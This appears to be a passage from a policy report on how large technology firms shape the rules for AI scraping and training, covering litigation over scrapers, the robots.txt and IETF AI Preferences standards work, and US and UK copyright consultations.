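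Amazon has commercial reasons too. Sellers pay it a great deal for advertisements beside its search results, and an agent doesn't look at them. Whoever supplies the agent can also decide which shop gets the order, so Perplexity might send its customers' orders to other shops.

Amazon's behaviour on other sites is harder to reconcile with its argument about consent. In April 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, a feature that uses an AI agent to order goods from other companies' websites for people shopping in Amazon's app. Some small retailers later complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out.

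A shop has to opt out to keep Amazon's agent away, but Perplexity's agent needs Amazon's permission to enter Amazon. Google similarly treats newspapers differently from YouTube.

The security argument doesn't fully account for the difference. Ordering from a small shop's website may well expose less information than using someone's Amazon account, so Amazon can reasonably ask for stricter rules on its own site. But the retailers objected to the lack of consent, and some may have had agreements with other sellers about where their products could appear. If security is Amazon's main concern, we would expect it to admit competitors' agents that identify themselves and pass a security test. If it wants to control who sells to its customers, it will keep refusing them or offer terms that only a partner would accept. The lawsuit fits both explanations, since Perplexity's agent allegedly hid its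 identity and also competes with Amazon for shoppers' attention.

### Can a court hold a firm to what it argued elsewhere?

Judicial estoppel is a doctrine that lets a court stop a party from winning with one argument and then relying on the opposite argument later. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), a dispute over a river boundary, the US Supreme Court listed three things to consider:

1. Do the two positions clearly conflict?
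2. Did the party persuade a court to accept the earlier one?
3. Would the change give it an unfair advantage?

The opponent doesn't have to be the same in both cases, so the musicians suing Google over its Lyria song generator could in principle hold the company to something it told the judge in its SerpApi case.

In Google's suit against SerpApi, SerpApi argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access to copyrighted works because the same material is available elsewhere on the open web. Google needed the court to reject this argument, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers did so in July. Six weeks earlier, Google had told the court in the Lyria case that the law protects a lock only if it controls every way of reaching the material. It's hard to see how Google would win both arguments on the same facts.

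But Google can point out that the facts differ. YouTube plays a video to anyone who visits, while SearchGuard controls who sees a results page at all. Some appeals courts also apply judicial estoppel only to statements of fact, so in those courts a firm can change its view of what a statute means. And Google's suit against SerpApi failed overall, so it is hard to argue that Google benefited from what it said there. A firm that loses an argument is generally free to make the opposite one next time, because no court has accepted the first.

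SerpApi found another apparent inconsistency. In 2023, while defending its own scraping in *J.L. v. Google*, Google told the court that scraping doesn't collect "personal information" because that term excludes publicly available information. In 2026 it cited the promises in its Privacy Policy as a reason to block people who scrape public results. SerpApi used the 2023 statement to undermine Google's reading of the policy. The statement would be weak grounds for estoppel, since Google was discussing a definition in the first case and its promises to users in the second.

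The larger inconsistency, between Google's defence of training and its attack on scrapers, doesn't qualify either. Fair use and access are separate legal questions, so Google can lawfully take different positions on them. The doctrine is meant to protect courts from being misled, and a company doesn't mislead them by asking for as much as each law allows.

Opponents can often use a statement from a firm's complaint in one lawsuit as evidence in another, though the firm may explain it away. For instance, a publisher could quote Google on how unpaid scraping affects a company's investment in content.

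Precedent is a stronger constraint. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Judge Gonzalez Rogers that a lock needs the copyright owner's authority, that rule would apply to Google whether it was suing or being sued. A firm that could be on either side therefore has a reason to hesitate before appealing. If Google appealed and won a broad reading of section 1201, AI developers, of which Google is one of the largest, would face more legal risk from every website with an anti-bot system. Google would probably still benefit overall because its crawler doesn't disguise itself. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon might fare worse because they have datasets of downloaded YouTube videos.

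### What a firm can do without a court

Google began restricting automated access to its search results before it sued SerpApi. In September 2025, it stopped letting programs request 100 results at once, so a company that tracks search rankings now needs ten requests to get the same results. Semrush, a large marketing-data company, confirmed that its costs for a full set of results had risen tenfold. When another company, DataForSEO, announced a cheaper method, Google blocked it within five days.

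Google also controls official access to its search results. It charges $5 per 1,000 searches through its Custom Search interface and allows no more than 10,000 a day. It no longer accepts new customers for the interface and will close it on 1 January 2027. A fuller interface is open only to partners with an agreement. An AI start-up that needed a million searches a day would need 100 times the Custom Search limit. SerpApi's lowest price is about $9 per 1,000 searches, or about $9,000 a day for that start-up. Novaknown thinks customers pay the higher price because Google won't sell them the volume.

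A firm can make changes like these without winning a lawsuit or having a judge consider whether an outsider's use would have been fair. Competition authorities can still intervene, and both an American court and the European Commission have ordered Google to share some search data. Google may have had good reasons. Bulk searches cost it money, and SearchGuard challenges any source it doesn't recognise, including marketing firms that pose no threat to Google. This suggests that Google was more concerned about cost than about excluding AI rivals. The partner-only interface is more selective, because Google decides which companies to serve.

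These measures don't fully replace a legal victory. SerpApi restored its service soon after SearchGuard launched, and its engineers have done so again after later changes. An injunction would have done more than any JavaScript challenge, partly because a company like Adobe is unlikely to buy data from a supplier that a court has ordered to stop. Still, each new obstacle takes SerpApi time and money to get around, and a smaller scraper might not manage it. Schwartz observed in November that Google seemed to be doing well at stopping many scrapers by other means.

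Firms can also rewrite their contracts. Facebook's ban on automated collection now covers logged-out visitors, which addresses the weakness that Bright Data exploited, though courts may still hesitate to apply a contract to someone who never accepted it. The judge dismissed Google's claims for lack of the owners' permission, so Google's next licence for a picture library could include a clause that authorises SearchGuard. Most licensors would probably agree because they don't want scrapers taking their pictures either.

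Requiring a login is the strongest form of private control. Each visitor must accept the terms, and the firm can invoke the computer-access law that did not protect LinkedIn's public pages. A login also drives visitors away. This matters much less to OpenAI, whose bulk customers need an account anyway, than to Google, which would lose advertising revenue if it required one for every search.

A platform can keep its pages public and still choose which crawlers to admit. Reddit uses robots.txt to tell search engines other than Google not to crawl its site, which gives Google nearly exclusive access to recent posts. The two companies began talks in July 2026 on renewing their licence. A new search engine that obeys robots.txt can't index recent posts unless Reddit offers it a deal too. If Reddit wins its New York lawsuit, a start-up that bypasses SearchGuard to collect posts from Google's results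 could owe Reddit at least $200 per violation.

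## Who writes the technical standards for refusing AI crawlers?

Reddit can admit Google and turn other search engines away with a few lines in robots.txt, but only because the companies that run those search engines choose to obey the file. Here is a short example for an imaginary newspaper that wants readers from search engines but doesn't want Google to train Gemini on its articles.

```
User-agent: *
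Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Each group of lines starts with a name and lists the parts of the site to leave alone. A crawler looks for a group with its own name and, if there isn't one, follows the group marked with an asterisk. Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, has no group here, so it may visit everything except the drafts. The second group covers the whole site because a single slash stands for every page.

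Martijn Koster created the robots.txt format in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site, according to Google's Gary Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines followed it by custom for over 20 years. Koster, Illyes and two colleagues wrote the formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, in 2022, and all but Koster worked at Google.

There is nothing sinister in Google's role in writing the standard, which mostly describes what crawlers already did. Some of its rules protect site owners. For example, if a server error makes a site's robots.txt file unreachable, a crawler must assume that it may not visit any of the site. The standard also came out shortly before ChatGPT, so Google probably didn't write it with AI answers in mind.

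The 2022 robots.txt standard covers only a crawler's visits, not what its operator does with the copies. If a site lets Googlebot fetch a page for search, nothing in the standard stops Google from using that page in an AI answer. The standard also doesn't block crawlers that ignore it. Koster and colleagues write that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise site owners who need real protection to use something like a password.

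Many operators ignore the file. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sony's AI laboratory, cites research showing that crawlers comply less with stricter instructions. Many crawlers rarely check the file, and some pose as crawlers with wider access.

### One crawler for search and AI answers

In 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that websites can list in robots.txt to tell Google whether it may use their pages to train Gemini. The same setting covers grounding, in which Gemini looks up pages and bases an answer on them. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the pages, so there is no separate Google-Extended crawler.

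Google's AI Overviews depend on Googlebot instead. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that this is because AI and the search engine are deeply entwined, according to Pixel Envy's *Website Owners Have Decreasing Control Over Their Presentation in Google's Results*. So the newspaper in the example has kept its articles out of Gemini's answers but not out of the AI Overview above its link.

Google's Robby Stein listed the options for sites in an interview covered by PPC Land's *Google faces publisher backlash over AI search control limitations*. A site can refuse all crawling, which removes it from search, or refuse snippets, the short previews under a link. Refusing snippets also keeps a page out of AI answers, but leaves a bare link that fewer people will click.

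Suppose Google would send a newspaper 100 readers a day without AI answers and 70 with them. The newspaper might get 50 if it refused snippets and would get none if it blocked Googlebot, so it accepts the AI answers. It can block a start-up's crawler and lose almost nothing, because the start-up sends it hardly any readers. Google can then write answers from articles that its smaller competitors can't use.

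In the worked example of the platform and the start-up, the platform's advantage came from material it owned. Google's advantage here comes from owning the route to readers, so it can get other people's material on terms they would probably refuse from anyone else.

OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search, so a site can refuse one and admit the other. Google seems to have considered giving publishers more control over AI search features than it offered. According to a techyes repost of the news, a document released in the US antitrust trial over Google's search monopoly shows the company weighing such options and calling one a "hard red line". The document is good evidence of what Google wanted for its own product, but it doesn't show what Google's engineers did in a standards body.

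Letting publishers refuse AI Overviews separately from search might help them less than they hope. If one recipe site opted out, Google could write the answer from another recipe site, and the first site's link would still sit below it. A local newspaper with the only report of a council meeting would gain much more. Google is now testing a separate opt-out after pressure from Britain's competition regulator, and promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that using it won't affect a site's ranking in ordinary results.

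### The IETF tries to write a vocabulary

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the IETF's technical direction, held a workshop on AI opt-outs in September 2024. It found that AI crawlers were treating robots.txt in very different ways. At the workshop, Illyes argued for building on the existing protocol.

The IETF approved a working group called AI Preferences on 7 January 2025. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group had to finish two documents by the end of August. One would define a vocabulary of uses that a site can allow or refuse, and the other would explain how to attach those preferences to pages, such as in robots.txt. The charter excluded technical enforcement. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the vocabulary. Illyes and Thomson edit the second document.

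At a meeting in Brussels in April, the group seemed close to agreement, but it then divided over a category for AI use. This meant feeding a page into a model that has already been trained, as a chatbot does when it looks something up. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that supporters said publishers want to control this use and expect new business models to depend on it. Opponents said the category was far too broad because so much software now contains AI. Under such a category, a site might be able to object to a tool that reads its pages aloud to a blind person.

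The opponents also feared that a voluntary preference would become a legal duty. They pointed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect robots.txt. Open Future correctly replied that this promise covers only training, but the worry was reasonable. The definitions in a voluntary standard may later become part of a legal obligation, so companies that would have to obey it have good reason to send engineers to help write it.

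In August 2025 the chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, saw no way to reach consensus on AI use and told the editors to remove that topic from the draft. The group's last call, the final check for agreement before a document moves on, still failed, and the deadlines slipped by a year.

### Are search and AI answers one use or two?

The group met again in Zürich that autumn, apparently at Google's offices, since the chairs' slides listed Google's guest network for visitors. Participants from AI developers that also run search engines argued that the vocabulary should describe what a user sees, not how the software works. A site could then allow a link with an excerpt but refuse a summary. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) doesn't name the companies, though Google and Microsoft are the obvious candidates.

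This sounds like a concession to publishers, because it treats search and AI answers as two uses. But a representative of one search company added that modern search needs AI training on the pages in its index. A site that refused all training might therefore drop out of search or rank badly. The participants' solution was to let a permission for search include whatever training search requires. (They couldn't agree on the word "search" either, so they called the category "Lederhosen" for the time being.)

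The search company was right about the engineering, since ranking has relied on machine learning for many years. It was also asking for a permission to train that sites can't refuse without losing readers, which only a search company can use. Two months earlier, Open Future had argued that using pages in a search system can be separated from using them to improve it.

Microsoft's position is the easiest to identify, because its engineers wrote it down. *A Vocabulary for Controlling Usage of Content Collected by Search and AI*, by Madhavan and three Microsoft colleagues (2026), proposes one vocabulary for pages collected by search or AI crawlers. In November 2025 several participants wanted to bring its ideas into the main draft. Most other participants' affiliations are harder to identify, because the IETF's minutes usually give speakers' names without their employers. One exception was Nate,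 who said he ran a small travel blog. According to the minutes, he didn't think a link under an AI answer was a fair exchange, because "no user will click 91 times".

By March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a minimum viable product. The IETF (2026) minutes for that month record a fear that sites refusing AI training would disappear from search results, which some called an imbalance of power.

In Toronto in April, a poll of the room strongly favoured a broad definition of AI training that covered machine-learning models in general (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The drafts use a narrower definition. The September draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines AI training as changing the parameters of a generative model, so a site can't use that category to refuse the training of a spam filter or a ranking system. This suits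 search companies and anyone who runs a spam filter. Some participants in Toronto had worried that a broad definition would cover harmless tools.

The September draft has three categories:

- AI training covers generative models.
- AI use covers pages fed into such a model, unless the user supplied them directly. This category had been missing from the August draft.
- Search covers links and excerpts but not summaries. Permission for it overrides a refusal of the other two, so a company may train models on the pages if it uses them only for search.

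The draft separates search from AI answers, as publishers wanted. A newspaper could write "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y" to allow search but refuse AI training and AI use, which seems to be what most newspapers want. But the draft carries a warning that its contents don't reflect the group's consensus, and it lets each company decide whether to follow a preference. A newspaper also couldn't easily check whether a model trained for search was used only for search.

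### Four companies agree on something smaller

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a much narrower proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to support it by 2027. The proposal uses the ordinary syntax of robots.txt, but a group of rules can start with the name of a purpose instead of a crawler. A site could refuse AI training by every company at once, without keeping a list of crawlers that grows every month.

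The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. Alissa Cooper, a former IETF chair, thinks this may not matter. She writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that site owners may adopt the signal because the largest companies read it. She also notes that people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had been active in the working group, while OpenAI had contributed very little.

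Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, reports that the companies will apply the signal differently. At Google, it will also cover grounding in Gemini. Microsoft has let sites use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit how its AI uses their pages. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that these tags will stop working as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. Site owners who rely on them and miss the change will lose their opt-out.

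Other groups had also grown tired of waiting. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, launched Content Signals in September 2025 and added them to the robots.txt files it manages for millions of customers. The default settings allowed search, refused training and left AI answers unspecified. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) started the same month with the backing of Reddit, Yahoo and several publishers. Sites that use RSL add a line to robots.txt that links to a licence, which can set a price per visit or per answer.

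| Signal | Who wrote it | What a site can refuse | Can it set a price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Koster, then Google staff with him | A named crawler's visits | No |
| Google-Extended | Google | Gemini training and grounding, but not AI Overviews | No |
| IETF vocabulary | Editors from Open Future and Mozilla | Training, AI use, search | No |
| Content Signals | Cloudflare | Training, AI input, search | No |
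| RSL | Publishers and platforms | Training, AI input, search | Yes |
| Shared training signal | Kelley, of Anthropic | Training by any company | No |

The companies behind the rival signals also have commercial interests. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it gains when more sites want to refuse them, and Reddit already sells access to its posts. Still, the signals without an AI developer behind them all cover AI answers, while the two that developers wrote for themselves cover them only partly or not at all.

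Too many signals would also be a problem. Hutiri and colleagues compare ten schemes, some for whole sites and others for single files. A start-up that wanted to respect all of them would have to write a lot of software, while Google could simply announce which ones it reads.

### What stops a company from packing the room?

Standards bodies try to stop companies from taking over in three main ways. Open membership lets anyone take part. Consensus rules prevent a narrow majority from outvoting everyone else. Balance-of-interest rules limit how many seats one kind of company can hold, and American bodies need them for accreditation by the American National Standards Institute.

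The US Supreme Court explained why such rules matter in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many states adopt as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and travel. At the meeting, group leaders directed the recruits by walkie-talkie. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

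The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that they were really lobbying the states, which antitrust law permits. The court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake and no official authority or duty to the public. A company may still try to persuade a standards body on the technical merits.

Nobody could repeat that tactic exactly at the IETF, because working groups don't decide by vote. Participants speak as individuals, and the chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, which depends on whether the group has dealt with the serious objections. Polls like those in Toronto only help the chairs see where people stand. But the IETF has no rule requiring a balance of interests, and rough consensus makes it much easier to stop a standard than to write one. A search company that is content to have no signal for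 AI answers needs only a few people with reasonable objections to block one.

The IETF chairs' slides, *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025), report that many new participants joined after the Brussels meeting, and that the apparent agreement then turned out to hide strong disagreements. The slides don't list the newcomers' employers, and some of the strongest objections were about libraries and disabled readers, not search engines, so the influx isn't clear evidence of packing. It falls far short of proving capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

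The time needed to participate is a less obvious obstacle. EDRLab, a European non-profit that develops e-reading software, describes discussions that run simultaneously through email, the software site GitHub and meeting chat, with mostly American participants from web backgrounds. Google can pay someone to follow these discussions, but a travel blogger has to do it in their own time.

JTC 21, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the EU's AI Act. These cover matters such as risk management and data quality in high-risk AI systems, not crawlers. They carry more legal weight than an IETF document, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law.

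In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. These shares matter less than they seem to because national standards bodies cast the formal votes, but the members still write the text. No comparable count exists for the AI Preferences group, where anyone can join by email and nobody has to say who pays them.

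### Does the outcome fit the economics?

The balance theory fits the case of AI training fairly well. Google and Microsoft need other people's pages, and they have agreed to honour one simple refusal signal from any site, including a competitor's. Obeying the signal also costs a start-up little, so it isn't a way to raise rivals' costs.

The concession is smaller than it looks, though. Most large developers had already promised under the EU code to respect such signals, and a single signal makes that promise easier to keep. Like the opt-out law imagined earlier, the signal also lets the four companies keep the pages they have already copied.

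For AI answers, the result looks more like entrenchment. Cooper notes that the shared signal could have used the group's definition of search, and that two of its backers hold nearly all of the web search market. With their support, "search yes, training no" would have been easy to declare. The companies instead chose the form of refusal that harms a search engine least.

Owning a search engine may not be the main reason the companies left AI answers out of the agreement, since all of them had a reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have much less search traffic to bargain with, might have welcomed a rule that kept Google from using its search engine to get material for AI answers. But a refusal of AI use would also apply to ChatGPT and Claude, which both look things up on the web.

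An innocent explanation is also possible. The group had nearly agreed on a definition of training but was still arguing about AI use, so the companies may simply have started with the part that was ready. If the group settles the other definitions and Google and Microsoft adopt them as quickly as they adopted Kelley's draft, that explanation will look right.

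## What do these firms ask for in government consultations, and do they get it?

Only a government can make every company obey the signals that engineers write to refuse AI training. Since 2023, American and British officials have run three consultations that covered AI training and copyright, and each drew more than 10,000 responses. Google, Meta and other developers asked each time for roughly the same freedom to train on publicly available material, but the results were quite different.

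| Consultation | What officials asked | What the firms wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office study (2023) | How copyright applies to AI, and whether the law should change | Recognition that training is fair use | A 2025 report that called some training fair and some not, and recommended no new law yet |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Which policies would keep America dominant in AI | Copyright exceptions for training | A plan that left copyright out |
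| UK consultation (2024–25) | Which of four copyright options to choose | An exception with an opt-out and few disclosure duties | Overwhelming opposition to the opt-out, which ministers reportedly stopped favouring in 2026 |

### Two American consultations

The US Copyright Office advises Congress but doesn't decide what counts as fair use. In August 2023 it opened a study with the notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), which asked for views on whether new laws or regulations were needed. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, Anthropic and Google all replied that training without permission is legal under fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). Google was content to leave the matter to the courts, Cader (2023) reported in *Copyright Office Shares Comments On AI Legal Issues*.

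The Copyright Alliance (2023) objected that the firms were judging training separately from what a model produces. It cited a case about a search engine that displayed thumbnails of a photographer's pictures. The court considered the purpose of the thumbnails, which was to help people find images, rather than the purpose of shrinking a file. The Alliance thought a court should likewise consider the purpose of an image generator. The Third Circuit took a similar approach to ROSS's search engine nearly three years later.

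In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office gave each side part of what it wanted. It expected many uses of works in training to be transformative, but thought that copying from pirate sites to generate competing works was unlikely to be fair use when licences were reasonably available. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned that making developers pay for licences would benefit the largest technology companies. The Office replied that licensing is always easier for companies with more money, and that this doesn't change whether a use is fair.

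The U.S. Copyright Office also suggested that developers could pay a percentage of revenue instead of a large sum upfront. In the example of the platform and the start-up, a one-off price of 0.7 a unit cost the start-up more than it earned, but it could always afford to pay a quarter of its earnings.

The Office recommended no new law for the time being, partly because hardly anyone had asked for one. Developers believed existing law allowed training, while copyright owners believed it protected them. Both the firms and their opponents got the lack of legislation they wanted, so we can infer little about influence from the outcome.

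The Copyright Office released the report on 9 May 2025 as an unusual "pre-publication" version. Less than 24 hours later, the administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. It had also fired her superior, the Librarian of Congress. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), it is uncertain how far the report will become the Office's policy. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, linked Perlmutter's dismissal to Elon Musk's interest in training on copyrighted works. The timing makes his suspicion reasonable, but proving capture would require evidence of why the White House acted.

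The White House invited comments for its AI Action Plan on any policy that would help with "sustaining and enhancing America's AI dominance", so AI companies began with an advantage. Google sent a 12-page response that called for copyright exceptions to let developers train on publicly available works (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI sent its own proposals the same day.

The plan came out in July 2025 and did not address copyright. In a speech that day, President Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. The government did not formally support the firms until September 2026, when the Justice Department submitted a statement in the OpenAI litigation.

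### The British consultation

British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it unless copyright owners opted out, with some duty on developers to disclose what they had used. It said it preferred the last.

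*Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), citing the government's progress statement of December 2025, reports that the consultation received 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through an online portal. Of the portal responses, 88% supported licensing in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option.

These figures cover only people who chose to reply, and creative workers had much more reason to do so than people who just use AI. They also leave out about 1,400 responses sent by email. Still, the margin is large enough to show that the opt-out had very little support outside the technology industry. The figures don't show that creators reject AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare point out that 86% of the 16,000 creators in a survey by Adobe, which sells AI tools, said they use generative AI.

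Parliament had required ministers to publish a full report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. Ministers reportedly said then that they no longer had a preferred option. They also didn't adopt the licensing rule that most respondents wanted.

### What do the firms say about their own material?

A firm that favours balanced rules should accept the same terms for its own material that it asks others to accept for theirs. The table shows how far four submissions met this standard.

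| Submission | Does the firm mention its own platform? | Would the rule it wants let others copy from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google to the UK government, 2025 | Yes, YouTube, as a partner of musicians and a user of robots.txt | Only if YouTube chose not to opt out |
| Google to the House of Lords, 2026 | Yes, YouTube, as a buyer of music licences | The same |
| Meta to the Copyright Office, 2024 | Only WhatsApp, as a start-up's route to students | Meta leaves opt-outs to the industry |
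| Microsoft to the Copyright Office, 2023 | It filed jointly with GitHub, its code-sharing site | Fair use would also cover rivals that train on public code |

Amazon isn't among the developers Bloomberg Law named, but large firms can also comment through trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told the Copyright Office that many works have no identifiable author and that an improved robots.txt would be an ideal way to opt out.

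#### Google in Britain

Google (2025) asked for the government's preferred option with fewer disclosure duties, although it called an exception without any opt-out the most competitive choice. It wrote that "training on the open web must be free." It argued that owners could refuse, but that refusing did not give them a right to be paid, because no single work has unique value to a model.

Google cited YouTube as evidence that opting out works, since YouTube uses robots.txt to control crawlers. This is a little misleading, because YouTube also relies on its terms and on technical protections. But the rule Google asked for formally treats Google and others alike. Both a newspaper and YouTube could opt out, and a rival could train on whatever either left open.

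Google also asked for a separate exception for commercial research. It didn't say whether owners could opt out of this one, but if they could, it would add nothing to the first. Britain's existing research exception overrides contracts that forbid such copying. If the commercial version did the same, a rival's laboratory might be able to copy any YouTube video it had lawful access to, whatever YouTube's terms say. YouTube would probably argue that a scraper's access was never lawful. Google didn't discuss this, so we can't tell whether it was prepared to open YouTube to its rivals or expected YouTube's other protections to hold.

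In January 2026 Roxanne Carter of Google told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee that Google shouldn't need a licence to train on material freely available on the web, but that it does pay for access to material that isn't, such as archives and specialised datasets. She gave Bloomsbury and Imperial as examples of British partners whose content Google wanted in its training data. Other platforms had declined to appear before the committee.

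Carter also said that a market is developing for "opted-out content". A year earlier, Google had told the government that it rejected treating an opt-out as a licensing mechanism. The two statements are compatible, since Google had only denied that an opt-out should lead to payment automatically. Her answer suggests that a publisher with something Google wants can opt out first and then negotiate, but that doesn't help a photographer whose pictures Google doesn't need.

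It also matters who can opt out. Lord Knight asked for a tool that would protect a single work wherever it appeared. Carter replied that Google's tool, Google-Extended, is "not a copyright control, it is a web publisher control," meaning that the site decides, not the author. The U.S. Copyright Office had already called site-level control insufficient, because authors often have no control over the platforms where their works appear. The arrangement suits Google, since its own platform, YouTube, then makes the choice for millions of musicians and film-makers.

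Carter said that protecting single works would require a reliable registry of who owns what, and that no such registry exists. That is true of the web as a whole, but Google has already solved a version of this problem on YouTube, where record companies could put pressure on it. YouTube's Content ID comes close to such a registry for sound and video on that one site, although building something similar for text would be much harder.

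In arguing against disclosure, Google told the government that courts can already order a developer to reveal its training data in a particular dispute. But copyright owners need a plausible claim before they reach that stage, and Google is trying to have the Lyria musicians' suit dismissed partly because they don't know what it trained on. Viscount Colville suggested that developers could deposit their datasets with a regulator, who would let owners search for their own works without seeing the rest. This would deal with Google's worry about trade secrets. Carter said she hadn't heard the idea before and would take it back to the company.

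The other witness, Guy Gadney, runs a small British company that makes AI tools for storytelling. He thought that anyone who uses copyrighted material commercially should pay, but said licences were hard to get. A music company once asked him for about £250,000 to license ten 30-second clips, and it took him more than a year to license a John Wyndham novel for a video game. He wanted to use these works in products, not to train AI on them, but his experience supports Google's claim that small developers would struggle if every use needed a licence.

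Google could offer investment that Gadney could not. Carter mentioned that Google had announced £5 billion of investment in Britain over two years, and she called a balanced copyright framework "a top consideration" in such decisions. Google didn't threaten to withdraw anything, but ministers who want data centres would have understood that copyright rules could affect its future investment.

#### Meta and Microsoft in Washington

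Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI developers could never license casual writing such as online reviews, because they couldn't find and negotiate with each author. The Office accepted that such writing may be particularly hard to license. But it also noted, citing the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, that platforms could license their users' posts together if the users agreed. Facebook and Instagram hold a great deal of this writing, so Meta could sell such licenses itself.

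In May 2024, about six months after the comment period closed, five Meta employees met 17 members of the Office's staff to talk about Llama 3, Meta's new AI model. In a letter summarising the meeting, Meta (2024) described how hospitals, universities and charities were using its models, and said that opt-outs were best worked out through collaboration within the industry. The letter didn't mention the posts on Facebook or Instagram.

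Meta's letter presented free access to its model as a benefit to newcomers. One of its examples was FoondaMate, a start-up whose AI study assistant helps more than three million students through WhatsApp. Meta later banned AI assistants in WhatsApp, which could affect a service like FoondaMate. Meta can do both without breaking any promise, but an official who had read only the letter would have learned about the free model and not the restriction on WhatsApp.

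Microsoft's joint submission with GitHub is harder to classify. The Office cites it for the view that licensing all training data isn't feasible and that training on less of it would make models worse. GitHub hosts code that other people wrote, so the two companies were asking for a rule that their users might dislike. The rule would do Microsoft little harm, since it could train on the same public code as everyone else.

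### Do comments change what governments do?

Most research on this question concerns rules made by American agencies. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies tended to change their rules towards what businesses had asked for, and did not do the same for other commenters.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and finds that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive a legal challenge while still deciding for themselves.

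Both findings can be right, because businesses may win most of the changes even if changes are rare. But Love's result suggests that a citation is not a reliable sign of influence. The Copyright Office, for example, cited Meta many times but rejected its view that AI training is generally fair use.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined the sources that commenters cite to officials. They collected 40 dockets (official files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten federal agencies. They removed very short comments and mass-campaign duplicates, then used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

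Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations.

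The researchers conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, Wagner's term for companies overwhelming officials with technical material. This is useful evidence, but comparing comments of equal length leaves out sheer volume, which was part of Wagner's worry. By the study's estimate, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A company that sends 60 pages where a charity sends six could still dominate an official's reading. The researchers also left out every document after the first in each submission, where a company might put its technical material.

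The sources that firms cite may not be independent. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, though businesses did this no more often than other groups did. Thirty-eight commenters, ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Google's British response, which was not part of the study, has 28 footnotes. Nine cite publications by Google or YouTube, and another cites a consultancy's study of Google's impact on the UK.

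The study probably doesn't include the Copyright Office's consultation. Its 40 dockets drew 13,698 comments, too few to cover both that consultation and the one on the AI Action Plan, and its sample comments seem to come from the Action Plan consultation. They are two nearly identical letters in which an animator and the owner of a small animation business complain that OpenAI and Google wanted special exceptions from copyright. The researchers removed duplicates like these because earlier work had found that mass campaigns have little effect on final rules.

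### What do the different results say about influence?

Similar submissions led to different results, and the purpose of each body explains the difference better than the submissions do. The Copyright Office started from the principle that using a protected work requires consent, and found that an opt-out system conflicts with that principle. The White House wanted to know how America could lead in AI. British ministers wanted to please both AI companies and one of the country's most successful industries, and ended up with no policy.

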